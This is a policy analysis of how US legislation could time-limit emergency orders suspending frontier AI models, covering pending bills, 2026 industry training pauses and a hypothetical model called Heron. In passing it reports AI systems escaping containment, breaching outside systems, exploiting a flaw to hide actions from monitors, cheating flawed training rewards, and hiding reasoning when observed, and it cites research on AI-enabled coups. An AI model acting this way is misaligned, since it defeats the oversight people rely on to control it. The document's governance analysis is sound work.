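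Sanders's earlier bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would make a restriction even harder to end. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This is the reverse of an approval requirement, because either chamber could keep the moratorium going by doing nothing, and the president could do so with a veto that Congress failed to override.

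The only fixed expiry date in the FRONTIER Act's history was in the draft it grew out of, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June 2026. That draft would have blocked state AI rules for three years. Its sunset would have returned power to the states but would not have limited any federal shutdown order. The FRONTIER Act's block on state rules has no end date. Under Trahan's revised summary of 19 November, states could instead keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does.

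Other bills would not authorize emergency orders, so there would be none to end. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced system. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that those guidelines would be voluntary.

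| Bill | What would end the restriction | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Lapse after 45 or 90 days, rescission or a court ruling | Under revision, with no new text released, on 29 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary's decision or a court ruling | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Repeal, for the ban; a working regulator with rules, for the pause | In the Senate Commerce Committee on 2 December |

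None of these bills was close to passing. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu said in November that Congress could still enact the AI Kill Switch Act before it adjourned. If it doesn't, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

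In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan AI bills next year but considers their scope and timing uncertain with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. The president would have less reason to veto an emergency power than a limit on one, so a bill that let his own officials order AI systems shut down might be easier to enact without an expiry date.

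### A senator declares an emergency

On 2 December 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency" and called for immediate and "bold action from Congress", according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*. He cited polls showing public opposition to data centres and dissatisfaction with Congress. He conceded that AI might turn out well without safeguards from Congress, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry".

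Bernie Sanders's speech had no legal effect. Only the president can declare a national emergency under the NEA, and no vote followed the speech, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026).

A presidential emergency declaration would not have given Sanders the pause or the ban in his bill, because no existing statute contains either. It would have let the president use existing powers, such as those in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which is poorly suited to stopping an American company from developing AI at home. Sanders was asking Congress for a new law, and he used the word "emergency" to argue that it should act quickly.

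Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. He is also due to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI, although the Senate sent his bill to the commerce committee in September.

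## How long should an emergency order over a frontier model last?

AI companies' own repairs in 2026 took from 11 days to about three months, which suggests that officials should review an emergency order over a frontier model every month or two. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from the companies. The right length also depends on whether it would do more harm to keep an order after the danger has passed or to let it lapse while the danger continues.

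### Two ways to get the date wrong

Suppose the president suspends Heron, a fictional model made by Northgate, for 90 days from 3 March 2028 because attackers are using it to attack hospitals. On 1 April, Northgate finishes a filter that stops the attacks. If the order stays in force until 1 June, its last two months protect nobody. Northgate loses sales, and hospital security teams can no longer use Heron to find weaknesses in their own networks.

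This mistake does more harm when rivals keep improving their models while Heron is offline. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that every week a company holds back, its competitors can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter. An order that outlasts its danger could therefore help a less careful developer overtake a more careful one. President Trump makes a similar argument about countries, that slowing down would let China catch up, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

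How far a developer falls behind depends on what the order stops. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that if a company delays pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks but continues its other research, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. If that is roughly right, an order that takes Heron away from customers but lets Northgate's researchers keep working would mostly cost the company revenue.

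Suppose the filter doesn't work and the order lapses on 1 June anyway. As long as Heron runs only on computers that Northgate controls, officials can issue a new order and the company can switch the model off within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. People may be hurt before that happens.

If Northgate publishes Heron's weights on 2 June, other people could copy the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A second order on 3 June would bind Northgate but not the thousands of people who might already have copies.

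A ban on publishing weights should therefore last longer than a ban on serving customers. It would also burden many developers less, since a company that sells access to its model can resume business without releasing the weights. It would be a greater burden on developers that had promised an open release and on outside researchers who need the weights to study the model.

### How long repairs took in 2026

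Several developers paused work in 2026 to fix safety problems, which gives some idea of how long such problems last. Many of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL training environments | About a month from April | It fixed flagged environments before reinstating them |
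| Anthropic | Usual work of about 150 product engineers and some researchers | Early April to early summer | A minority of teams had not met their security targets |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Many other workloads stayed paused |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Some smaller runs were still on hold on 1 September |
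| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | "Several weeks", disclosed on 31 August | Some still needed manual review or a better monitor |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Outside reviewers had not verified all its fixes |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | It may extend the delay |

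OpenAI's two pauses in August came after its agents breached Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company isolated risky workloads from the internet and expanded its monitoring, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that the monitoring alone used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

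Twenty-three days later, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training again and, before resuming, had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The August repairs had evidently not removed all of the danger. Repair times are therefore better evidence of when a company thought it had solved a problem than of when the danger ended.

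In October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research described several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that they had not verified the fixes.

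Anthropic's pauses had several causes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the April freeze addressed flawed training environments, some of which rewarded models for cheating. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. It paused the higher-risk environments after its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describes the delay to Anthropic's next model as a precaution, not a response to an incident.

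Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check these dates. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November start date and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of the training of those models.

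Most of these pauses stopped training, but an emergency order over Heron would take a released model away from its users. The closest case is the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June. Under an order, officials would also have to agree that a repair worked, which might take much longer than the repair.

### How far the frontier moves during an order

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with 50 per cent reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported a doubling time of 4.2 months under a stricter standard of 80 per cent reliability. At those rates, the best model at the end of a 90-day order could handle tasks 1.6 to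 2 times as long as the best model at the start could.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single index. In September 2026 it reported that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the top score would rise about 3.5 points in ninety days, a fifth of the difference between the scores of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later.

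Progress may be speeding up. According to UNN, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. But METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours, and the best models have reached that range.

These figures help estimate what Northgate loses from a needless month offline, but they are almost no help in judging whether Heron is still dangerous. Both are averages over many tasks, while Heron's danger to hospitals depends on a few specific abilities, whether attackers can get past its safeguards, and whether the hospitals have repaired their software. Software repairs can remove that danger even as the averages rise, and a new jailbreak can increase it without changing them.

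If rival models will soon be able to do everything the attackers wanted from Heron, suspending Heron alone will protect hospitals less each month. Officials should then either restrict the other models too or lift Heron's suspension.

### A simple model of the review interval

A short calculation can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose officials review an order every T days and lift it at the first review after the danger has ended. Since the danger may end at any point between two reviews, the order outlives it by T/2 days on average. If the danger lasts D days on average, officials hold about D/T reviews. Let each review cost as much, in staff time and disruption, as C days of needless restriction. The total cost is then about:

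C × D/T + T/2

Reviewing more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is smallest when T is the square root of 2CD. If a review takes up 10 days (C) and the danger lasts 60 days (D), T is the square root of 1,200, or about 35 days.

| Days between reviews | Cost of reviews | Average overrun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 42.9 | 7.0 | 49.9 |
| 35 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 34.6 |
| 45 | 13.3 | 22.5 | 35.8 |
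| 90 | 6.7 | 45.0 | 51.7 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why legislators don't need a precise estimate. Any interval between about a month and six weeks gives nearly the same result. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on a provisional order is close to the best interval in this example, and its 90-day limit on later orders does about 50% worse. The comparison makes the bill's limits look slightly worse than they are, because a developer could apply to have an order lifted earlier.

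The best interval changes slowly with the assumptions, doubling only if either C or D quadruples. It is about 15 days if dangers last only 11 days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, and 60 days if they last 180.

The most important omission is the risk that officials lift the order while Heron is still dangerous. Suppose each review carries a 2 per cent chance of this mistake, and the mistake causes as much harm as 1,000 days of needless restriction. The expected burden of each review then rises by 20 days, from 10 to 30, and the best interval rises from 35 days to 60. If Northgate would publish the weights as soon as the order ended, the harm might be a hundred times greater, and the same formula would give an interval of about 490 days.

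Taken literally, this implies that officials should hardly ever review the most dangerous models, but it assumes that they can do nothing about the 2 per cent. They could test the model more thoroughly before each decision, or keep the weights restricted when they let customers return. Either would reduce the risk of a wrong lapse without keeping the whole model offline for more than a year.

The calculation also assumes that officials lift the order once they find that the danger has ended. Presidents have renewed declared emergencies for decades, and no review interval helps if the person in charge wants to renew regardless. The calculation leaves out Northgate's incentives, too. A review next month gives the company a reason to finish its repair by then, so frequent reviews might shorten the danger.

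### Fixed terms

An official cannot easily reinterpret a fixed expiry date, but the date isn't tied to the danger, so the order will nearly always end too early or too late. The FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 and 90 days appear to be the only detailed proposal for expiry dates on emergency orders over AI models.

Other proposals set fixed periods for routine development. Amodei recommends that the law make developers wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen it substantially. It would apply even if no one had determined that there was an emergency. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work.

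Lifland, whose group favours a much longer slowdown, supports the idea but projects that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. His estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will improve itself. His case for a longer wait also does not show that an order over Heron should last longer, because that wait is meant to slow the whole field, while the order is meant to allow time for a repair.

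However long an emergency order lasts, the effect of its deadline depends on what happens if officials miss it. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law would require the government to test frontier models before release, but would let developers release them if testing did not finish in time. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a rule restrains developers only if the testing agency has enough staff to keep up. An emergency order that lapses on a fixed date has the same weakness, and the consequences would be worse because officials have already found a danger.

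### Terms tied to a technical test

Tying the end of an order to a test can make the order last as long as the danger does. OpenAI used such a test when it held back its largest training run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Anthropic set exit criteria for each team it had moved to security work, and will begin pretraining its next model only when it is satisfied with its progress. Anthropic's June proposal for federal law, as Khan describes it, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail required tests.

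Tests work best for a narrow defect. If attackers used a known technique to get past Heron's safeguards, officials could try the technique and its variants against the new filter and count how many succeed. A general danger, such as the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, is much harder to test for, and Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure it.

Events in 2026 support that caution. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". OpenAI had encouraging results for its Astra model. In one test, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But 80,000 Hours reports that in safety tests Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when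 told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe.

An order over Heron that ended as soon as the model passed such a test might lapse while the danger remained. But if Northgate had to prove the model safe first, the order might never end, because no test can prove that yet. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary judgements. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block models but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science.

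A test is therefore more useful for ending an order early than for setting its maximum length. If Northgate passes on 1 April, Heron can return that day. If the result is unclear, an official must still decide again by the fixed date and give reasons.

### Terms that need wider agreement

A third approach requires more people to agree to each renewal of the order. The best-known version is Ackerman's, in which each renewal needs a larger majority in Congress, but nobody appears to have proposed one for orders over AI models. The Center for American Progress suggested a congressional override, which differs because a restriction would continue if Congress did nothing.

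Proposals from AI companies and their employees do not specify how long an emergency order should last. After Amodei's essay in November, OpenAI's leaders suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Such limits would restrict the system's ability without setting the length of an order. In a July open letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to help develop tools for slowing AI development but did not say how long a slowdown should last or who should renew it.

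Requiring wider agreement to renew an order would guard against an official who keeps renewing it for convenience or to put pressure on a company, but it would also make it more likely that an order lapses while it is still needed. Members of Congress know less about Heron than the officials who test it, so they would be better placed to decide whether a long shutdown is justified than to judge whether a filter works.

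Congress would also have to vote less often than officials review the evidence. If a vote is four times as burdensome as a technical review, the formula gives an interval of about 70 days between votes, compared with 35 between reviews. Officials could then reassess Heron roughly once a month, and Congress would vote after every second review.

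## What would a working termination clause for AI emergency powers contain?

A working clause would let the president suspend a dangerous frontier model at once, but end the suspension after about a month unless both chambers of Congress voted to continue it. It would also block the methods that presidents and governors have used to get around earlier limits. The table gives one version in plain language, with periods that Congress could adjust. Neither House bill from July 2026 contains all of these rules.

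| Rule | Failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Act expires on 30 June 2031, a declaration after 30 days and an order after 35 | Presidents renewed declarations for decades | Officials can miss a deadline by mistake |
| After 30 days, a declaration continues only if Congress approves it by joint resolution, for up to 70 days at a time | A veto protects an emergency that both chambers oppose | An order can lapse while it is still needed |
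| Each chamber votes within 21 days of a declaration | Leaders and committees avoid votes | Votes take time from other business |
| Every calendar day counts, whatever a chamber's rules provide | The House stopped the clock on the tariff emergencies | Time runs out during holidays |
| For a year after a lapse, the president may not suspend the same model over the same ability without Congress's approval, except once, for seven days, after a new attack | Wisconsin's governor declared the same emergency again | Congress's mistakes are harder to correct |
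| During that year, officials may not use another law to the same effect | Presidents replaced an expired export law with IEEPA | The rule may block legitimate action |
| No federal money may go to enforcing an expired order or running a model under one | Officials may carry on after the deadline | A shutdown costs so little that the rule barely affects it |
| If a court strikes down Congress's vote or a time limit, the power ends 30 days later | Presidents kept powers after courts removed the vetoes attached to them | One lawsuit could end a power the country needs |

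### Dates for the statute, the declaration and the order

If the orders expire but the statute doesn't, a future president can use the power on systems that Congress never considered. The Congressional Research Service gives this as one reason for sunset clauses. AI changes so quickly that a definition of a frontier model written in 2027 may be out of date by 2031.

The proposed date, 30 June 2031, falls in a year without a federal election and about six months after a new Congress takes its seats. Deadlines at the end of December have often produced only short extensions. Orders issued before then would run only until they expire, so none could last beyond early August 2031.

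The two House bills let officials act without an emergency declaration. Requiring one would let Congress approve an emergency as a whole while officials reviewed each order every 35 days. This would not delay the president, who could declare the emergency and issue an order on the same day.

### How to write the approval vote

Some scholars doubt that approval requirements are always constitutional. The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute over the REINS Act, a bill that would stop major regulations from taking effect until Congress approved them. Critics say this amounts to a one-chamber veto, because agencies already have the authority to make the rules and either chamber could block a rule by withholding its consent. Defenders reply that the bill would withdraw that authority and leave agencies able only to propose major rules. No court has decided the question.

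A new AI statute could avoid most of this problem by granting the power for only 30 days. On day 31 the president would have no authority left for a chamber to veto. The statute should also specify that approval extends how long the president may use the power but doesn't expand what he may do with it. Under H.R. 3908, a U.S. House bill, approval grants no authority at all. An AI statute shouldn't copy that rule, because it would be unclear where the president's power after day 30 came from.

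To guarantee a vote, the clause could require each chamber's leaders to introduce an approval resolution the day after the declaration and remove it from committee 10 days later. Both chambers should vote on the same text. Under a useful rule in H.R. 3908, a chamber that has received the other's resolution holds its final vote on that version.

A short extension after one chamber had approved would also protect against accidental lapses, but it carries a legal risk. A 2017 law on Russia sanctions automatically lengthens a waiting period if both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, and again if the president vetoes it. The Congressional Research Service considers the validity of such extensions unsettled, because they let a vote that never became law change how long a legal restriction lasts. An extension that depended on one chamber's vote would be even harder to defend, so omitting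 it and setting the voting deadline nine days before the declaration lapses is safer.

### Repeat orders and other laws

The ban on repeat orders should depend on what the model can do, not on who was attacked. The exception for a new attack lets the president respond immediately, but he could use it only once, so he could not issue a series of seven-day orders.

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. According to Lawfare, by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of a supply chain risk designation and a government-wide ban. A government that cannot use one law may use another, so a termination clause has to cover any measure with the same effect, whatever reason the official gives. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is easier to avoid because it depends on the official's reason for acting.

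A rule based on effect could also protect a company from measures it deserves. If a court found that Northgate, a hypothetical company, had stolen the data it used to train its model, Heron, the court should still be able to order the company to stop using Heron. The clause would therefore exempt court judgments under laws that apply to every business.

Congress cannot stop a later Congress from creating another emergency power. H.R. 3908 provides that no later law overrides its limits unless that law expressly refers to them. A court would probably treat such a provision only as a guide to interpreting later statutes.

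### Penalties after an order expires

A developer may obey an expired order because it is unsure whether the order has expired. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House, sets civil penalties of up to $10 million for each day of a violation, and up to 10 years in prison for a wilful one. If the government claimed that some event had extended the order, Northgate's managers would be taking a serious risk by switching Heron back on.

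The clause should therefore require the order itself to state its last day, and protect anyone who relies on that date. A clerical error might let Heron return too early, but officials could correct the date by serving a new notice before that day.

Cutting off funding would put more pressure on officials than on the company. The Antideficiency Act already makes it a crime to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided. No one appears ever to have been prosecuted under it, so it is probably only a modest deterrent.

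### If a court strikes down the limit

Courts usually leave the president's power in place when they strike down a control on it. The 1987 spending case was an exception, but the trial judge first had to study what Congress had intended, as *City of New Haven, Conn. v. U.S* records. The ruling removed the president's only statutory authority to delay spending for policy reasons, according to a congressional report that Budget Counsel (2016) reproduces. A fallback clause would end the power along with the control, without requiring a judge to reconstruct what Congress had wanted.

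The main objection is that such a clause might improperly pressure judges. Dorf (2015), in *Coercing the Judiciary, Hypothetically and Kansas-Style*, distinguishes fallbacks that save as much of a statute as possible from those that frighten judges into upholding it. His real example of the second kind is a Kansas law that would have ended funding for the state's courts if they struck down a change to how the judiciary was organised. Dorf thinks the law was invalid because a judge worried about losing funding is not impartial. The scholar Eric Fish replied that nothing in the Constitution protects a branch of government from bullying.

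Even if Dorf is right, ending an emergency power is very different from defunding a court, because it would take nothing from the judges and would restore the law as it stood before Congress granted the power. A judge might still hesitate to strike down the approval vote if that would put Heron back online during an attack. The 30-day delay reduces this pressure and gives Congress time to pass a corrected version.

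The fallback would also change who wanted to challenge the limits. The president would have good reason to leave them alone, since he would lose the power if he won. Northgate might challenge the vote that protects it, hoping to end the whole power. The fallback should therefore apply only after the final appeal, and only to Congress's vote and the time limits, so that a defect in a reporting rule would not end the power.

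### Restraining a model and commandeering one

The government can restrain a model by suspending it, limiting who may use it or barring the developer from publishing its weights. It commandeers a model when it makes the developer supply, run or alter the model for the government's use. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act authorises officials only to suspend or restrict models, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not let them use the systems they shut down.

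In February 2026, Pentagon officials told Anthropic that they might invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software without the company's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts thought this would be an unprecedented use of the Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands and that its ambiguities help both sides. An order to supply an existing model would presumably be easier to defend than an order to build a version without its usual limits.

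In an older precedent, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He told Congress the next day that he would accept its decision, but Congress did nothing, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days after the seizure. A seizure that continues unless Congress objects can therefore last as long as Congress does not act.

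#### Does commandeering need tighter limits?

Research on AI and concentration of power gives another reason for caution. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who try to seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. AI systems that could do these people's work would weaken that check, especially if a leader had exclusive access to the most capable systems or could make them personally loyal to him. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes.

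A president who commandeers a frontier model gains some of the power these writers fear. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, both of which could help a government control its population.

This argument has limits. Both papers are mostly theoretical, and a few weeks' use of one model would not by itself let anyone seize a country. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about the heads of AI companies, and a government with no power over those companies could not check them. During an attack on hospitals, federal defenders might have good reason to use the best available model, even if its owner objected.

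Tighter limits on commandeering still seem justified, mainly because expiry dates work less well for it. When a suspension expires, Northgate can itself switch Heron back on, but if the government holds a copy of Heron, someone in the government has to stop using it.

| | Restraining a model | Commandeering a model |
|---|---|---|
| President may act alone for | 30 days | 14 days |
| Each approval lasts up to | 70 days | 35 days |
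| Who holds the weights | The developer | The developer, which runs the model for the government |
| Changes to the model | Officials may require safeguards | Officials may not remove safeguards unless Congress approves that separately |
| If Congress cannot meet | One 15-day extension | No extension |

A suspension could also give officials exclusive access to a capable model, if the order barred the public from using Heron but let federal agencies continue. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover this, because it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Under the clause, exempting federal agencies this way would count as commandeering and would need its own approval. Hospital security teams outside the government could keep their access under the ordinary rules.

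### Weights, data and derived models

If an order destroyed Heron's weights, its expiration would not restore them. The clause would therefore forbid any order to delete or permanently alter the weights, and would require Northgate to keep a secure, encrypted copy. Someone could still steal that copy, which is a real drawback if the model is dangerous.

When an order to commandeer a model ends, the government may still have copies of the weights or recordings of users' conversations, so stopping its use of the model is not enough. Under H.R. 3908's wind-down rule for money, unspent funds return to their original purpose and related contracts end when an emergency does, but the bill has no comparable rule for digital copies.

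A comparable rule for AI would give the government 14 days to return or delete any weights, user data and altered versions of the model it had obtained, along with any new models it had trained on the model's outputs. An outside inspector would check the agency's systems, and a named official would certify the deletion under penalty of perjury. A court could keep sealed evidence for a pending case. The government might lose a useful defensive tool, and no inspector could prove that every copy was gone. Stopping officials from taking the weights at all is much safer, so Northgate would run the model for them.

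The clause also needs a rule for derived models while the order is in force. The FRONTIER Act's rule for models trained on a restricted model's outputs could also cover a small translation model that cannot carry out attacks. Under the clause, the developer could get the restrictions on a derived model lifted by showing that it lacked the dangerous ability. Any remaining restrictions would end on the same day as the order on Heron.

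Only the ban on publishing model weights would continue after the order ended. It would last another 60 days because publication is irreversible. The 60 days would have to run whether Congress had rejected the order or failed to vote on it. If a chamber could shorten that period by voting no, its vote would be the kind of legislative veto that *Chadha* forbids.

### Evidence for legislators

Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get its technical evidence from the department that issued the order. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published relevant methods, and can issue a provisional order without an assessment. The Secretary must consult the official responsible for AI security but does not need that official's agreement.

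The clause would require that every member of Congress receive an independent assessment within 10 days of an order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could prepare it with outside testers. It would describe what the model can do, whether its safeguards work, whether other available models can do the same, and what the testers could not establish. In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, members had no independent answer to the question about other models, which was central to the dispute.

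A classified annex could contain attack methods and intelligence, and every member of Congress should be able to read it. The public part should give the main conclusion. Otherwise, the executive could ask for a vote on evidence that nobody can discuss publicly.

The finding could advise Congress but could not itself end or extend an order. The head of the Government Accountability Office answers to Congress, and *Bowsher v. Synar* held that such an officer may not carry out the law. Ten days is also short for testing a frontier model, so some findings would be inconclusive. And Northgate would have to give another group access to its secrets.

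### If Congress cannot meet

An attack might prevent Congress from meeting. The ARTICLE ONE Act delays the start of its 30-day period until Congress convenes, which could leave the president acting alone for months. A fixed extension is safer. If neither chamber recorded a quorum between day 15 and day 30, a suspension would continue for 15 more days and then end.

The extension depends on a recorded fact rather than the approval of congressional leaders, because requiring their approval could raise the same constitutional problem as a vote outside the lawmaking process. A friendly majority could abuse the rule by staying away, but it would gain only 15 days. The greater drawback is that a suspension could end while Congress was still unable to meet.

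The government has already drafted roughly 56 "presidential emergency action documents", some of which may be designed for use when an emergency disrupts the legislature. H.R. 3908 would require the president to give these documents to congressional committees. If any of them cover AI, legislators should see them before writing a termination clause.

### Heron from March to August 2028

Suppose the clause is in force when attackers begin using Heron against hospital networks.

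| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The president declares an emergency |
| 3 March | He suspends public use of Heron until 7 April |
| 13 March | Testers confirm the danger in a finding for all members |
| 15 March | The president orders Northgate to run Heron for federal cyber teams, for at most 14 days |
| 22 March | Both chambers have approved the emergency and the suspension |
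| 24 March | The president signs the approval, which extends the emergency to 9 June |
| 27 March | The House refuses to approve the federal use of Heron |
| 29 March | Federal use ends |
| 7 April | Officials renew the suspension to 12 May on new evidence |
| 12 April | Last day for the government to delete data it obtained |
| 12 May | Officials renew the suspension again, although Northgate has built a filter |
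| 9 June | The Senate has declined to extend the emergency, so the suspension ends |
| 12 June | Commerce sends an export control letter against Heron, which a court blocks |
| 20 June | Attackers get past the filter and disable a clinic's network |
| 21 June | The president uses the exception for a new attack and suspends Heron until 28 June |
| 26 June | Congress approves a new suspension |

The House's refusal left the original suspension in force, because members voted on the two orders separately. In May, officials had the right to renew the order for 35 days, but it still ended on 9 June because it could not outlast the emergency. The export letter failed even though Commerce described it as a measure against foreign access.

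The clause also allowed a harmful mistake. The Senate judged the filter good enough, and Heron was available to attackers from 10 to 21 June. If the president alone had decided, he would probably have kept Heron offline, but he could also have kept it offline for years even if the filter had worked. If Congress had not approved the new suspension in June, the ban on publishing weights would have protected the public from an irreversible release until 27 August.

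### Is Congress too slow, or too divided?

Congress can act within a month. On 9 March 1933, it passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day, three days after President Roosevelt closed the banks. In 2008, the House rejected a financial rescue plan on 29 September, then passed an amended one on 3 October, 13 days after the administration sent its first draft.

A 30-day limit on the president's power gives members of Congress time to read the technical finding, which a limit of two or three days would not. The House rushed the 1933 law, debating it for about 40 minutes when most members had no printed copy. Presidents kept using the peacetime economic powers it gave them for more than forty years.

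Division within Congress is a stronger objection, because one chamber could end an order by refusing to cooperate. In 2008 the stock market crashed on the day of the first vote, which helped change members' minds. The danger from an AI model may be much less visible until someone is hurt. But if an order continues when Congress is divided, the president can keep a model offline with the support of 34 senators. The risk of an early lapse seems acceptable for a shutdown, which Northgate can reverse and officials can repeat after a new attack. That risk would be harder to accept for a ban on publishing weights, so that ban lasts longer.

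### If the executive ignores the date

No clause can force a president to obey it, but one that states a calendar date leaves him less room to claim that the deadline has not arrived, as presidents did with the War Powers Resolution's limit on unauthorised wars.

The clause should also let people outside the government enforce it in court. Court rulings have ended emergency actions before, as when Truman returned the steel mills on the day he lost his case. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can authorise one of its chambers to sue, but the chamber would still have to show a concrete injury of its own. Northgate and any hospital that relied on Heron could easily show one, so the clause should give them an express right to sue.

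The government's access to a commandeered model should be set to shut off automatically at the deadline, so that an agency can't keep using it out of habit. A determined president could still send agents to seize Northgate's computers, and then the limit would depend on judges ruling against him and officials refusing to help. Davidson and his co-authors fear that with a capable enough AI system, a president could need help from fewer officials.
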